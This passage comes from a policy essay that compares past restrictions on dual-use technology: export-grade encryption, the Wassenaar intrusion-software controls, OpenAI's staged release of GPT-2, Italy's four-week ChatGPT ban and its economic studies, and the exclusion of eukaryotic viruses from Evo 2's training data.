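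These percentages measure exposure, not actual theft. The export rules were also not the only cause. Each attack also needed a mistake in the software or the protocol, and programmers had kept the weak modes long after they had any legal reason to. The most common of the 512-bit primes was added to the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the government lifted the controls. But neither attack would have worked without a weak mode to fall back on, and those modes existed because of the rules. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the regulations had directly harmed people using modern encryption.

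The monthly formula in the previous section would have excluded most of this damage because it only covers the period when a restriction is in force. After a single announcement repealed the rules, removing their effects still meant changing millions of servers. After another attack on leftover 1990s encryption in 2016, Adrian told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

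### What the intelligence agencies gained

The security benefit of the controls is hard to quantify and compare with these costs, because the results of interception are secret. A foreign official whose messages the NSA read in 1995 probably never found out. The Economic Strategy Institute said that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", but outsiders had little way to detect such an impact.

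The controls probably helped agencies read messages for a while, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, even when hundreds of foreign alternatives exist. For an agency that reads messages every day, delaying strong encryption by even a few years is valuable. The gain probably shrank over the decade, starting with the most careful targets, who had the strongest reasons to find a better product. A few intercepted messages may have outweighed all the harm the controls did, and nobody outside the agencies can rule that out.

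The NSA also had other ways to get the information. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could break a widely shared 1024-bit prime, far stronger than export grade, with special hardware that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That would let it read the traffic of about two-thirds of the virtual private networks (VPNs) they measured. Leaked NSA documents describe a system for decrypting VPN traffic, with a target of 100,000 keys an hour. The researchers think the details fit this kind of attack, but accept that the agency may have used another method. Either way, the NSA seems to have kept substantial access after the controls ended. That weakens the argument that it needed companies to sell weak products, at least for targets important enough to justify the expense.

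### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement on controlling exports of arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list, mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. Such spyware can copy a person's messages and switch on the microphone of a phone or laptop. In 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had used spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team against Ethiopian journalists living abroad. A government that gets into a journalist's computer can find and imprison the journalist's sources. Later measures, such as prosecution, are weak here because the police who would investigate may work for the government that bought the spyware, so the case for acting at the point of sale is fairly strong.

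The problem was the wording of the definition, which covered software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate this software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. But a security researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program to prove it is real, and explaining that program to a foreign manufacturer could count as exporting the controlled knowledge. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* describes the definitions as too vague and says they caught legitimate security work.

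Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that later renegotiated the controls, makes the same complaint in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Moussouris writes that the wording covered disclosing flaws, responding to break-ins and working together on defence across borders, "threatening catastrophic delays for defenders". An engineer in California who spots an attack on a German hospital can't wait weeks for a licence to explain it. As the head of a company that helps others handle reports of flaws, Moussouris has an interest in the matter but is also well informed about it.

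In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to implement the Wassenaar controls. It would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. Many security companies and researchers objected, and the department withdrew the draft to write a new one. The same year HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to break into phones and passed the flaws on to the manufacturers. HP cited the difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar controls. One sponsor's withdrawal is weak evidence of a wider loss, but it shows that legal uncertainty could discourage defensive work even though the American rule never took effect.

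The members agreed on exemptions in 2017. According to The Executive Brief's *“Fix this code” triggered the Fable 5 ban*, these were meant to let defenders share information about flaws, analyse malicious software and coordinate their response to incidents across borders without risking prosecution. The exemptions barely weakened the control on spyware, since a company that sells spyware needs flaws to stay open and has no use for permission to report them to the manufacturer. It took the members four years to agree on this narrower restriction, which removed much of the harm to defenders while keeping the control on spyware.

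It is less clear whether the remaining control did much good. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the spyware trade grow despite export controls. The trade might have grown faster without the controls, but they are unlikely to have stopped the most determined customers, because sellers can avoid licensing by using a middleman.

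### How far the comparison with AI goes

Critics of limits on AI models often cite both precedents. The encryption case supports their argument less than it seems to, because encryption is mainly protective. Criminals can use it to hide, but one person's strong encryption doesn't break anyone else's. A model that is good at finding flaws can help its user attack people who have never used it. Lawfare criticizes export controls on chips, but accepts that a model as capable as Claude Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Doing nothing could therefore do much more harm than it did with encryption.

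The harm from withholding a model would also arise differently. FREAK and Logjam were possible because companies had built a weakness into widely used software. A developer that withholds a model may leave existing flaws unrepaired, but it doesn't add new ones. Withholding is more practical for a hosted model than it was for encryption, where the methods were already in print. An open-weight model is more like Karn's disk, since nobody can recall the copies once it is released.

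Intrusion software is a closer match for AI than encryption is, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. But the 2017 exemption for reporting flaws is hard to copy. It depends on what a person does with the information, and an official can check whether the report reached the manufacturer. A model has to answer before anyone knows what the user will do, so a similar exemption for AI would require the developer to know who is asking or to watch what happens afterwards.

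## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Governments imposed the controls on encryption and hacking tools, but in February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, restricted its own work. It announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it worried that people might misuse the full one. GPT-2 is very weak compared with the models of 2026, and anyone can now download it. But it was the first deliberate test of staged release for a language model, and enough time has passed to compare OpenAI's fears with what happened.

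GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this over and over it can continue a passage for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had approved of. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The announcement listed four likely misuses:

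- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped a staged release would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also thought AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as biologists and security researchers already had. In the announcement, which Dario Amodei co-wrote, OpenAI called the decision an "experiment" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

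### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the plan of publishing larger and larger versions in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a change of stance. The table gives the size of each version in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. (OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

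| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Published a paper, but not the training data or training code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Began sharing the two larger versions with chosen partners, and published samples of text from all four |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a report on its findings and a standard contract for sharing models |
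| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The exact date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI's partnerships were an early case of vetted access, in which four research institutions could study the full model while the public had only the smaller ones. OpenAI also gave outsiders who wanted to build detectors about 250,000 samples of text from each version, including the versions it was still holding back. This was an easy way to reduce the harm of the restriction, since people can study a model's writing without having the model.

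### What OpenAI learned while it waited

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the articles and chosen which to show, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

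The Cornell team also asked people to score the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is an argument from marginal risk, and its baseline was the 774-million version, which OpenAI had itself published in August. Measured from the 355-million version, published in May, the increase was 0.84 points instead of 0.19, which is risk creep on a small scale. The score also doesn't measure how many attempts a writer needs to get a good text, and OpenAI had said in May that the full model made coherent text easier to produce.

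The second line of research was detection. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages, and it caught about 95% of what the full model wrote. But OpenAI thought a detector working alone would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. To see why, suppose a website gets a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so 84% of the flagged posts would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to 9%.

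Text from larger models was harder to detect, but detectors trained on that text were more reliable. Access to the strong model, or at least to its output, therefore helped defenders. OpenAI gave detection as a reason for finally publishing the full model, though it recognised that publishing the detector too would help people evade it.

A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models could then write propaganda for each. Automated detectors did poorly on this material, although they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 in this way, but it did not show that any group had. It also identified a danger specific to publishing a model's parameters,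 because a user has to be able to alter the model to train it on propaganda.

OpenAI also watched for real misuse, and by November it had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

The research was useful, but it probably could not have changed the decision. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans. By November it knew that people believed the model's text, that extremists could adapt the model and that detection fell short of OpenAI's own standard, but it published anyway. It had not said in advance how bad a result would have to be to stop the release. By then, however, other developers had published larger models, so stopping would have achieved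 little. OpenAI said that it completed the plan partly to give others a full example of a staged release.

### Two students with a copy

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had come close to publishing one. In June Leahy announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, and planned to release it on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. The model turned out to perform much worse than OpenAI's, and Leahy decided against publishing it.

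Later in August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish one. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the value of the computing at about $50,000, which Google supplied, and said that slower methods would cost much less. They followed four steps:

1. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using the short description in OpenAI's paper.
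2. They removed duplicates, very short pages and pages that weren't in English.
3. They adapted the program behind Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings.
4. They trained a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which predicted text about as well on most of the standard tests.

Grover's developers had also adopted staged release and were holding back their largest models. But their code was available, and the students got much of what they lacked from it. How well one developer could limit access to a capability therefore depended on what other developers published, even those who also favored staged release.

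The students argued that keeping the model secret wasn't protecting anyone if two beginners could reproduce it, and that defenders needed strong models to detect machine-written text. Their first argument is somewhat overstated, because a spammer in 2019 may not have had $50,000 of free computing, and two able students at a leading university aren't typical beginners. Still, anyone who wanted a model of GPT-2's full size could download the students' copy for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. During those months, the restriction could stop only people who hadn't heard of the copy or didn't want to use it.

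The students' dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. OpenAI published only a sample of GPT-2's training data, even after it released the full model in November, so researchers used the students' version. In February 2023 people downloaded it about 1.2 million times, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook trained its language model RoBERTa partly on OpenWebText, and OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa. OpenAI's own safety work therefore benefited from a dataset that two students had made because OpenAI wouldn't share its own.

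### Critics and defenders

In 2019, the magazine The Gradient published the best short statements of both sides. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, one of the magazine's editors, distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. People who know about Photoshop are more likely to doubt a strange photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons won't save anyone from fallout, so Zhang concluded that publicity protects people from deceptive technology better than secrecy does. GPT-2's published samples also contained obvious mistakes, such as unicorns with four horns, and Zhang doubted that anyone could misuse text of that quality directly. Withholding the model would stop other researchers from checking and building on the work, and might lead other laboratories to become secretive. Zhang wrote that if OpenAI really thought the danger was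 serious, it should wait a short time and commit to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman was less worried about convincing long articles than about thousands of short comments that make an opinion look popular. Fake comments don't need to be consistent for a whole page, and readers who know fakes exist still can't tell which comments are genuine. Zelikman expected somebody to reproduce the model within a few months, but thought withholding it was still useful because researchers would debate publication over a case where mistakes would do little harm before they faced one with higher stakes.

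Zelikman had the better argument about the threat itself. The comparison with Photoshop is weak because general suspicion doesn't help much when each fake is one ordinary sentence among many. Zhang's point about quality applied to long articles, and the Cornell surveys suggest that even those could fool many people if someone picked out the good ones. But Zelikman's argument depends on attackers having no other model, and Zelikman predicted that they would soon have one, which took about six months.

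The charge that the delay hindered research is partly right. Outsiders couldn't study the full model or build on it, and more than five groups spent money repeating work OpenAI had already done. A complete prohibition would have hindered research more. By summer, a company had used GPT-2 to make a tool for completing computer code, and a public website let anyone try the smaller versions.

Zhang's larger worry about secrecy is harder to judge. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* points out that GPT-2 was for years the last OpenAI language model that could really be called open. But OpenAI's later secrecy also had commercial advantages, and it might have closed its models without the example of GPT-2.

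Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Next Web thought a fair headline would have been that OpenAI had improved its text generator. Instead, after OpenAI briefed selected journalists ahead of the announcement, a rush of stories described an AI too dangerous to release. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline "overwrought", though she granted that GPT-2 was far more fluent than earlier programs. The words "too dangerous" don't appear in OpenAI's announcement, and The Next Web itself described the advance briefing as normal practice. Whatever OpenAI intended, the coverage partly achieved what Zhang wanted by making the public aware that machines could now write plausible text.

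OpenAI's staged release set a norm among some developers for a few months. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover each held back a large model, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a version the size of OpenAI's May release. Others released larger models before November. In 2022 Stability AI tried something similar with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first on its own computers, but somebody leaked the parameters 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes the leak and notes that staged release was still in dispute, although some researchers recommended it. The leak left almost no time for serious research on the model's social effects, which Solaiman says takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

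Anthropic revived the idea in 2026 with its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November of that year, staff at both companies feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release at all. This was Zelikman's harder case, though nobody can show that the argument over GPT-2 left the companies better prepared for it.

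### Why nobody saw any misuse

OpenAI may have found no misuse for any of three reasons. GPT-2 may not have been useful to criminals, in which case the delay was needless. The delay may have worked by keeping the model away from them. Or people may have misused GPT-2 in ways too small and scattered for anyone to notice.

The timing suggests that the delay did not prevent misuse. If only a lack of access had kept criminals from using GPT-2, they should have started in August, when they could download both the Brown students' copy of the full model and a half-size version that was nearly as convincing. OpenAI had still seen no cases of misuse by November. Jack Clark (2024) wrote in the newsletter *Import AI* that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later moved to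 Anthropic, had good reason to want the original decision to look wise.

Scattered misuse is much harder to rule out. A fake restaurant review doesn't show which program wrote it, and a detector that misses one text in 20 and wrongly flags many people's writing can't be used to measure how common such reviews are. OpenAI was looking for criminals who discussed their methods or shared their code, and a careful spammer does neither. But a few thousand fake reviews do limited harm, and people already wrote them by hand. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, and it probably caused little too, since it lasted less than nine months and left most users with a usable smaller model. Unlike the encryption rules, it didn't leave weaknesses in other people's software.

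### Whether the fears came true

Clark's essay is the fullest assessment by anyone who took part. OpenAI predicted the kinds of misuse correctly but misjudged their timing and importance. Clark thought the most disruptive effect of language models as of 2024 was a flood of low-grade writing that people produced to make money online. This wasn't among the misuses OpenAI had listed, and the people responsible needn't have meant any harm.

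Clark gives two reasons for the mistake. OpenAI had imagined what an organisation with its own skills would do if it were malicious, but few such organisations exist, and large-scale abuse came only with products like ChatGPT that anyone could use. OpenAI had also tested too little. It had supported a study of fake news articles, but had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. Clark now argues that people who correctly foresee a danger are still bad at predicting when it will arrive and how severe it will be, which is a serious problem when they use the prediction to justify a restriction today. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, picked out the same lesson.

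That is a good argument against restricting GPT-2 for long, but a weaker one against watching for the danger, because the feared ability did arrive. In 2025 Clark, in *Import AI 414*, described a large study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was better than human persuaders at leading people to both correct and false answers. Clark had judged the harm modest before that study, though success in a persuasion experiment doesn't show that a propaganda campaign would succeed. Clark still supports one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

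Clark also suspects that the slow release led to more copies of GPT-2 than an ordinary release would have, because other researchers built and published similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related point in an October 2022 email to the board, which became public in a lawsuit and which Willison (2026) quotes. Altman wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing equally powerful ones. He was also thinking about competitors' funding, and neither he nor Clark offers a measurement. If they are right, withholding a model can increase the number of similar models in circulation. By February 2025 Altman was saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing parameters (Willison, 2025), though he was commenting on the company's general policy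 and added that not all his colleagues agreed.

Falling costs would have ended the restriction anyway. Clark estimates, very roughly, that training the full GPT-2 cost between $50,000 and $100,000 in 2019 and between $250 and $500 in 2024. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) gives an even lower figure, but for the smallest version, which OpenAI never held back. Even if OpenAI had persuaded every laboratory in 2019 to keep such models private, a student could have trained one by 2024 for a few hundred dollars.

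## Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023

The harm done by delaying GPT-2 is hard to estimate because few people had ever used the full model. In 2023, millions of people were already using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT when Italians suddenly lost access to it for four weeks. People in France and Spain kept access throughout, so economists could estimate the harm done by a national ban by comparing the countries.

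The Italian regulator banned ChatGPT to protect privacy, not to stop users from planning attacks, so the case is a poor guide to how well a ban prevents catastrophic misuse.

### The regulator's order

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about it in the press, and issued an emergency order against OpenAI on 30 March. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list its four grounds:

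- OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it collected.
- It had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but it did not check anyone's age.

The order told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while the investigation continued. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy overnight. After a video meeting between the two sides on 5 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April. The company had to:

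- explain on its website how it trained models on personal data, and show users this notice before they signed up
- let people object to such use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- let people have false information about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, erased
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- ask Italian users their age when they returned

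ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI had added an online opt-out form, expanded its privacy policy and put up a "welcome back" page for Italians with links to the new information. The Garante also wanted a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, but allowed OpenAI to deliver these after the service returned.

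### The first estimate and its replacement

The main studies of the ban use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If output fell by 10% among Italian programmers and by 4% among French ones, researchers would attribute the six-percentage-point difference to the ban, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

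In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made a first estimate of the ban's effect while it was still in force. They followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

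The 50% fall applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only to users who named a company or other organisation in their profile. On a given day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 such users in Italy, so about a dozen fewer people published a release each day. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who named no organisation showed no effect.

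Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison. They now measured whether a user had done any of several productive things on a given day, such as saving new code, closing a reported problem or publishing a release. The ban had no significant overall effect on this measure. But Italians closed fewer reported problems, and the fall was clearest among experienced users.

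Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing something productive on a given day rose about two percentage points from 23%, and other programmers accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code and that they couldn't spot the faults. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

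The headline result changed because the researchers used a bigger sample, stopped relying on a rare event as their main measure and separated beginners from veterans. The new result also has weaknesses. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the week before the ban, when there should have been no effect, and found none on most measures. But among beginners, the measure of accepted changes fell that week by about half as much as it later rose during the ban, so part of the apparent improvement may be ordinary variation.

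### A third study with the opposite result

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the whole ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. They found that Italian programmers produced 6.4% less during the ban. Output fell 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, who had seemed to benefit in the other study, and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

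| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | About 8,200 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban studied | First five working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did anything productive that day | Number of productive actions per week |
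| Main result | Down about 50% for two days, among users with a listed organisation | No overall change, beginners up | Down 6.4%, beginners down 15.2% |

When Bonabi and colleagues analysed the first week of the ban separately, they found an even larger fall of 8.7%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in almost exactly the same days. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by Bonabi and colleagues' argument that four days is too short a period to show the effects of losing ChatGPT. The choice of measure doesn't explain it either, since the 2024 paper also counted actions and still found an increase among beginners. The ban began just over a week before Easter, when people's working habits change, and the two teams corrected for this differently, which may partly explain the disagreement, though nobody has shown that it does.

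Another of Bonabi and colleagues' results is puzzling. After ChatGPT returned, Italian programmers spent 9.6% more effort than before the ban on reviewing code and discussing it with others. The researchers attribute the increase to renewed access to ChatGPT, but the same programmers also had access before the ban, and losing it caused no significant drop in this activity.

The evidence supports a small loss at most. If the 6.4% figure is right, the average programmer lost the equivalent of 1.3 working days over the four weeks. Regular ChatGPT users would have lost more, because the average includes people who never used it. None of the three studies covers work in private projects, where companies keep most of their code.

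These figures are not a reliable guide to the effects of a ban today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost it, and much worse at programming than the models of 2026. A similar ban now would take away a far more useful tool, although users would also have more alternatives than the few available in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that Italians could still use two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. Output fell about as much in programming languages that Copilot supported as in those it did not, which suggests that few people switched to it.

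### How people got around the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their location, so people in Italy could keep using ChatGPT if they made themselves appear to be elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper found that Google searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban. On an index of relative popularity from 0 to 1, the ban raised searches by 0.52 that day and by 0.21 on average over the week. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, so they couldn't tell how many of the people searching went on to use one.

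They did have such figures for Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians connecting through Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth over the week, while the number using its ordinary entry points barely changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost output because they were busy finding a way around the ban. But setting up a VPN doesn't usually take two days, so the loss of ChatGPT itself is at least as good an explanation for the drop in releases. Their data do show that ordinary people started looking for a way around a national block within one working day. VPNs worked only because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. They couldn't restore access to Claude Fable 5 when the US order of June 2026 led to its shutdown for all users.

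Kreitmeir and Raschky point out in the later paper that many companies forbid VPNs on their computers, so getting around the block was probably harder at work. This would fit the first paper's finding that only users with a listed organisation published fewer releases, though a drop of a dozen releases a day can't prove it. If so, the ban most affected people whose employers enforced such rules. It also did less to protect the privacy of VPN users, because they were still giving OpenAI their data.

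### Share prices and financial analysts

The largest estimate of the ban's cost comes from the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian firms more exposed to generative AI with those less exposed. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed firms did about 9% worse, and the effect was greater for smaller firms.

This loss is too large to be the value of the work firms failed to do in April. A share price reflects many years of expected profits, and even a firm that closed completely for four weeks would lose only about 8% of one year's output. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter regulation to follow. Something else may also have hurt the same firms that month, which is always a risk when a study covers one country and one event.

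The version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses instead on financial analysts. It uses software that detects machine-written text to estimate how much they relied on AI. Italian analysts used AI less during the ban, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Such detectors make many mistakes, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, but there is no reason the mistakes should have changed at the end of March. Comparing analysts of the same company also rules out most explanations involving the company itself. These results are stronger evidence of people using ChatGPT for real work than the share prices are, but a missing forecast is a much smaller loss than 9% of a firm's value.

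Later research on ChatGPT's outages suggests the same. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that while ChatGPT was down, share prices varied less and moved less in response to trades. They take this as a sign that fewer investors were trading on good information. Users can't get around an outage with a VPN, so these results avoid the main problem with the Italian data. But people who expect a service back the same day may behave differently from people who have lost it indefinitely.

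### What the ban achieved for privacy

None of these studies put a value on the privacy the ban protected, so they can't show whether the ban did more harm than good. For four weeks, OpenAI collected less new data from Italians. The ban did nothing about the personal data OpenAI had already used for training, and ChatGPT could still give false information about an Italian to someone in France.

The ban's lasting benefits came from the changes OpenAI made to end it, whereas the American encryption rules did damage that outlasted them. Some of OpenAI's changes were weak. A child could get past the age check by typing in a false age, and the opt-out form helped only people who knew about it. But the improvements reached people well beyond Italy, the only country that had lost the service. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI had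 made the additional information available to people across Europe and, in some cases, outside it.

A milder measure might have brought the same benefit. The Garante could have ordered the same changes with a deadline and left ChatGPT running in the meantime. Jeremy Bertomeu, an economist who co-wrote the share-price study, complained that the Garante had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials" (Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*). He wanted a cost-benefit analysis first.

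The slower part of the case gives some reason to doubt that this would have worked as well. The Garante's investigation continued after ChatGPT returned and ended with a €15 million fine, imposed in November 2024 and announced the following month. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without finding the company innocent. The ordinary procedure therefore took more than a year and a half to produce a penalty that was later annulled, while the ban got results in four weeks. Still, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante by 3 April and was willing to change its service, so it might have done the same if the Garante had only threatened a ban. The Garante imposed the ban first and set out its conditions 12 days later.

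## Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data of biology models

Italy's ban took a product away from people who were already using it. A developer can act earlier, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Nobody noticed a sudden loss, as Italians did, because nobody had used a version of Evo 2 that was good at these viruses.

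### How Evo 2 works

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The biology model Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world.

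The training data didn't label which mutations are harmful, but the model can still recognise many of them. Organisms with a badly broken gene tend to die out, so their DNA is rare in nature, and the model gives it a low probability. A mutation that makes a gene much less probable is therefore likely to be harmful. Brixi and colleagues tested this on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations cause breast cancer. When they added a classifier trained on laboratory results, it identified the harmful mutations better than the rival models they tested.

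Evo 2 can also write new DNA, one letter after another. *Evo 2*, a retrospective by Arc Institute, which led the project, describes how researchers used the model to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and slowed the growth of their target bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The result also shows why people would worry about a model that could design human viruses equally well.

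Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so its developers can't recall it after release. They therefore excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The exclusion is much broader than that aim requires, because it also covers viruses of cattle and wheat. Excluding animal viruses makes some sense, since they sometimes spread to people, but the exclusion also makes the model less useful to vets and plant scientists.

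### How much ability the exclusion removed

Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 was bad at predicting the letters of human virus genomes. Its probabilities were unrelated to how mutations affect viral proteins in the laboratory. When the researchers tried to get it to write a human viral protein, it did about as well as chance.

These tests show that Evo 2 is bad at human viruses, but they don't show how much of this is due to the exclusion. Viruses might be hard for any model because they mutate quickly and differ enormously from one another, and the developers didn't train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with smaller models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of DNA. They trained models of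 five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each with and without viral proteins in the training data.

They then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation score where 1 is a perfect match. For viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.124 lower when trained without the viral data. The gap was wider in larger models. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score by 0.196 with the viral data but by only 0.071 without it. For all other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 with or without the viral data. The exclusion therefore had the effect its supporters hope for, at least in these models, and the effect may be greater in larger ones.

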